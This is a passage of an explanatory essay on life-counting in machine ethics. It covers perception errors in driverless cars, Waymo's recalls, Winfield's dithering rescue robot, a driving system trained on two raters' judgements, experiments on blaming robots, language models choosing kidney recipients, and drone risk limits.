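A defender of life-counting can reply that the calculation already accounts for uncertainty. The car that is only 20% confident the three people are there stays on course because their deaths count for a fifth as much. On this view, the Tempe and San Francisco crashes were failures of perception, and a car that follows fixed rules also needs good perception.

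The reply is right if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that people detected with 20% confidence are really there 20% of the time. In 1,000 such alarms, three people would be there in 200. Staying at full speed would kill 600 people and swerving would kill 1,000, so comparing expected deaths leads to the better policy, even though it gives the wrong choice in the 200 real cases. No rule using only the confidence figure could do better with those two options.

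But a detector that is calibrated overall can still be wrong in conditions where the error causes more deaths. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 alarms happen at night, and that 65 of those are real, compared with 135 of the 900 in daylight, so the total is still 200. At night, staying kills 195 people and swerving would kill 100. The car stays anyway, because its software always estimates a 20% chance that the alarm is real. Engineers can correct this by checking night-time alarms separately, but they first have to suspect that night makes a difference. They also have few emergencies to check against, since even a large fleet has very few serious crashes.

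Discounting for uncertainty can't help when the software doesn't detect any. In Tempe, the system's design hardly allowed for the possibility that Herzberg would walk into the car's lane, so a calculation of expected deaths would have been wrong without showing much uncertainty. The designer can add a general allowance for unidentified errors, but the software can't use the same faulty estimates to calculate how large that allowance should be. The evidence has to come from tests, near misses and crashes, and it usually supports broad precautions such as driving more slowly past schools.

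One software update can correct an error across a whole fleet, as defenders of driverless cars rightly stress, but the update may not work. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Its recall filing reported no collisions. In November 2026 the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

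The same month, California barred Waymo from its freeways, calling its cars there "an imminent hazard to public safety". In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes cars repeatedly entering construction zones and says Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every market. The company still has a strong injury record on city streets, but these incidents suggest that a low crash rate in one setting is weak evidence that the software's estimates are sound in another.

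They are also a reason not to trust fixed rules too much. The law requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, so they don't have to estimate whether a child is about to run out. This is a good rule for the kind of hidden danger that a count of detected people leaves out. Waymo's cars drove past the buses anyway, which shows that the rule still depended on software that could recognise when it applied.

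## Robots built or trained to save the most people

In a laboratory, engineers can remove most of the perception problems that cars face on the road. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot built to keep other robots out of danger. A tracking system gave it every robot's position, and its software already contained a map of the only hazard. It never failed when one other robot was in danger, but when two were in danger it often saved neither.

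### The robot that kept switching

The hazard was a "hole", a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The rescuing robot, called A after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, had to cross an arena without entering the square. A second robot, H, stood in for a person. H couldn't detect the hole and drove straight towards it, but it turned away from obstacles, so A could save it by getting in its way.

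Every half second, software simulated about 30 moves that robot A could make and predicted what would happen to both robots over the next ten seconds. Winfield and colleagues explain the idea with a simpler case in which a robot has four moves. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
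| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the move that is least dangerous for the person, which here is bumping into her. That move also has the lowest total, 8, so adding the two columns would give the same answer. The robot in the arena did use a sum, which combined a pull towards its goal with a stronger pull towards anyone in danger.

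When H was the only one at risk, A rescued it in every run. The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. A saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, for a total of 22 rescues out of a possible 66. If A had ignored H2, it would probably have saved H nearly every time, for a total of about 33 rescues.

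A also had time to save one of them in the 14 failures. The videos showed A starting towards one robot, detecting the danger to the other and changing direction, which Winfield calls dithering. The software started afresh from the latest positions every half second, with no memory of what A had been doing. This helped when only H was in danger, because each new simulation corrected the errors in the last one. But when H and H2 were in almost equal danger, a tiny change in position could reverse A's choice.

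Suppose robots H and H2 are in opposite directions from A, each four seconds away, and each will fall in after five seconds. If A keeps going towards one, it arrives with a second to spare. If it drives towards H for one second and then turns round, it needs another five seconds to reach H2 and arrives too late. The simulations did not account for this lost time because they modelled A carrying out each move for the full ten seconds, when it might abandon the move after half a second.

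Either rescue would save one robot, so counting lives couldn't settle the choice. A only had to pick one, by a coin toss if necessary, and stick to it. One of Winfield's readers quoted a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which robots facing two equal harms do this. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any such rule because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a respectable reason, but almost any rule would have saved more of the robots.

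### What later versions changed

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the decision software in a form that let a computer check every possible run. Their version adds up the harm to everyone to minimise the number of people harmed. They tested it on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the centre and two people, each with a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step.

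The computer proved that the robot would save either person whenever it had a clear path to them and detected that they were in danger. But the computer also calculated that the first person would never fall in and the second would fall in 71.8% of the time. Nobody had programmed the robot to value the second person less, but it always began by driving to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal, and from there the hole lay between it and her. As with the Waymo outside the school, the decision that mattered came before the software had detected anyone in danger. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the program evaluates one action at a time, so it can't predict when a harmless-looking move will leave it with only bad options.

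In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) applied the idea to humanoid robots. Their software imposed the best option only if it scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which stops small errors from reversing a decision. But if two people were in equal danger, neither rescue would lead by 0.2, so a robot that followed this rule literally might carry on towards its own goal and save neither. The experiments used only one stand-in for a person, so they didn't test this.

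Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, replaced the single score with a ranking. The robot compares plans first by how close they would bring the person to danger, then by how well they achieve its objective, then by its own safety. All plans that keep the person far enough from the danger count as equally safe for that person. A log records each comparison, so an investigator can see why the robot moved. The researchers also formally verified the decision software, but they again used only one stand-in. They note that Asimov's laws, which they used as a test code of ethics, offer no way to choose when a robot can save only one of two people. These later robots were easier to check than the first, but none of the experiments repeated the case in which the first robot had failed.

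In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield gives a practical reason for starting with consequences. A simulation can estimate them, but it is much harder to see how to build a robot that acts from duty or virtue. This is true of duty in general, but many specific duties are easy to program. For example, a ban on entering the next lane needs far less computing than a simulation of everyone nearby.

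### A driving system trained by two raters

Engineers can also train a machine on people's judgements instead of programming a rule. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Ethical Decision Head* with a system that takes over when a car is about to crash. They wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. In each, the car could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They blocked braking because the system was meant only for crashes that braking couldn't prevent, but this also removed the option of slowing down before hitting someone, which would have helped in Tempe.

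Under the study's utilitarian standard, the correct action was the one that hit the fewest pedestrians, although a utilitarian would also count the car's passengers. Swerving left was correct in 100 of the 200 scenarios, staying on course in 60, and swerving right in 40.

The human feedback came from two people at a college who had never studied ethical theory. They compared pairs of possible responses and chose the more ethically appropriate one. From their choices, a second program learned to give each response a score $R$, using the formula

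$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

If A and B have the same score, a rater is equally likely to choose either. If A's score is higher by 1, a rater has a 73% chance of choosing A. The learned scores made up 70% of the reward that the driving system was trained to maximise, and a reward programmed by the researchers made up the other 30%. The system therefore learned mainly from what two people thought was right, and much less from a count of casualties.

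The system gave the correct answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Across all 200 scenarios it never swerved left, the action that was most often correct. A system that always swerved left would have been right half the time. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the system on their programmed reward alone, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The two figures probably come from different measurements, since 36 correct answers out of 40 make 90% and 37 make 92.5%, but that can't explain so wide a gap.

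Mbrice and colleagues blame the raters' bias against intervening. Psychologists have often found that people judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm caused by doing nothing. According to the study, these raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm towards someone else, even when redirecting it would have reduced casualties. This bias could explain why the system stayed on course too often, but not why it swerved right and never left, since swerving in either direction is an intervention.

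Something in the training or the scenarios must have contributed, and one of the study's graphs suggests a cause. The learned reward levelled off while performance under the utilitarian standard kept falling, which the researchers describe as overfitting to noise in the raters' preferences. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the system "learned human ethics as humans practice it".

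Two raters are also too few to show what people in general prefer. If half of all people were biased against intervening, both members of a randomly chosen pair would have the bias a quarter of the time. Mbrice and colleagues accept that their finding is about these two people. Visitors to the Moral Machine, by contrast, strongly preferred to save the larger group and had only a slight preference for the car staying on course.

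The study shows that training a machine on people's judgements is an unreliable way to make it count lives. Designers who have settled on life-counting can instead program the count directly and test it. Those who want the machine to reflect people's judgements need many more raters, and shouldn't mark its answers against a standard that the raters may reject.

### Blaming a robot for doing nothing

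People may expect different things from a robot than from a person in the same position. In 2015 the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues tested this with a version of the trolley problem. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) used a slightly improved version of the same story. Four miners are in a train without brakes that is about to hit a wall. A repairman, or an advanced repair robot, can divert the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Participants say whether diverting the train is permissible, learn what the repairman or robot did, and rate how much blame he or it deserves.

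Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) summarise the findings of Malle's team in *Innocence over utilitarianism*. People blamed a human more for sacrificing one person than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot about equally for either. When they rated how wrong the decision was, they were harsher on the human for acting and on the robot for not acting.

Komatsu and colleagues then ran one experiment in Japan, with 503 people in the final sample, and another in both Japan and the United States. People in both countries blamed robots more than humans for failing to intervene, a pattern that an earlier Japanese study had not found. Some participants refused to blame a robot at all, for example because it was only following its programming. In the first experiment, 16% of the Japanese participants who read about the robot refused, compared with 32% in earlier American studies.

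Other results are less consistent. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports an experiment in which people rated the morality of acting at 38 on average and doing nothing at 64, with almost no difference between decisions made by a human and by an AI. Sundvall and colleagues describe a follow-up by Malle's team in which people judged robots differently from humans only when the robots didn't look human. By contrast, *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by their intentions.

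People could blame a robot for doing nothing in a crisis without wanting it to count lives. Sundvall and colleagues suggest that an idle robot makes people wonder why anyone gave it the job. To avoid this complication, they used a story in which the rescuer always acts. Two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three people end up in the water. A lifeguard has time to reach either the motorboaters or the fisherman.

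Under the life-counting rule, the lifeguard should save the two motorboaters, but participants judged a robot lifeguard more favourably if it saved the innocent fisherman. In the first study, however, they did not judge a human lifeguard more harshly for saving the motorboaters. The full project included eight experiments with 3,752 people and a web survey of about 19,000, which found the same preference about robots. When everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally at fault, people instead wanted the robot to save the two.

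People wanted the robot to count lives when the two sides differed only in number. When one side had caused the accident, fault mattered more than numbers, at least in a choice between one person and two. The experiments don't show whether people would still want it to save the fisherman over twenty drunk passengers.

This is a problem for carmakers, because a car that brakes in its lane and hits five people may be blamed more than a human driver who does the same, even if braking is the safer policy across the fleet. But blame after a crash is a poor guide to what the car should do, because the people who blame the repair robot for doing nothing don't have to justify the alternative to the miner on the side rail.

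### Two patients and one kidney

Sometimes every option saves the same number of lives. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave AI language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, a series of cases and asked which of two patients should get a kidney. In the main experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Counting lives gives no reason to prefer either patient, because one of them gets the kidney either way. A fuller utilitarian calculation could favor one of them, because an 18-year-old usually has more years to gain than a 90-year-old, and a parent's death also harms the children.

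The models mostly agreed with the majority of people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They differed more over dependents. When patients differed only in how many dependents they had, most people chose the one with more, but one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the one with fewer.

The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. Across 14 pairs of patients, 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. The 17% reflects disagreement between people, and one person who answered the same question sixty times, as each model did, would probably be consistent too. The uniformity matters if many hospitals rely on the same model. If 83% of doctors favoured the younger of two patients, some older patients would still get kidneys, but a single model used everywhere might give them almost none.

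In a separate test, the researchers added a way to stay undecided, such as flipping a coin. People sometimes chose it, but the models rarely did. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models choose it more often, although they still didn't match people's pattern of uncertainty. The study's models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best, so newer ones may behave differently. The researchers also stress that these simplified choices leave out much of what a real allocation policy must consider.

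Flipping a coin to decide which of two patients gets a kidney takes a few seconds and gives both the same chance. A model that always picks the same one doesn't give them an equal chance, and sometimes its choice is because of a difference that people think shouldn't count. Winfield's robot had the opposite problem of repeatedly changing its choice.

### Counting the people under a drone

Rules for drone flights rely on counting people, yet few people raise the objections to them that they raise to counting lives in crashes. In Europe, operators who want permission for a riskier flight commonly use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. It classifies the flight by the drone's size and speed and by how many people live or gather below. In the latest version, each tenfold increase in population density generally raises the risk class by one, and a higher class requires stronger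 safety measures. The target is no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours.

The calculation behind such a limit is simple. If a drone crashes $c$ times an hour, there are $\rho$ people per square metre below, and a crash kills everyone within an area of $A$ square metres, then

$$\text{expected deaths per hour} = c \times \rho \times A$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone crashes once every 10,000 hours, each crash covers 20 square metres, and everyone below is outdoors.

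| People per square kilometre | People hit per crash | Expected deaths per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 10 |

This drone could fly over the first two areas within the limit. To fly over the third, it would have to crash a tenth as often or do less damage in each crash.

Nobody under the drone can complain of being singled out, as the helmeted rider can, because the calculation uses only the number of people and not who they are. The flight also doesn't depend on hitting anyone, whereas the surgeon in Foot's Transplant case needs the patient's organs. Officials set the limit long before any drone fails, when they can still require a better drone or a different route, or forbid the flight.

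Counting people to choose the route is a little more controversial. Replacing a 10-kilometre flight over a town with 500 people per square kilometre with a 30-kilometre detour over countryside with 50 reduces expected deaths by 70%. But having few neighbours doesn't lower the risk to each person under the detour. If the drone flies at 72 kilometres an hour and its crashes are spread evenly over a strip 100 metres wide, then on the same figures each flight gives a person outdoors below it about a 0.3 in a billion chance of dying. With a hundred flights a day, someone who was always outdoors would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 100,000.

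People under the detour have the same complaint as the lone driver, but theirs is much easier to answer. An operator could spread the flights over ten equally long routes through equally empty country, which would cut each person's risk to a tenth without increasing the expected number of deaths. On the road, giving the lone driver the same risk as everyone else meant accepting more deaths.

A drone that loses power may have to come down near somebody. If it can reach only a crowded square or a path with one walker, it is in the position of Foot's trolley driver and may head for the path. But operators can mark empty landing sites along the route before take-off, so that a failing drone seldom has to choose between people.
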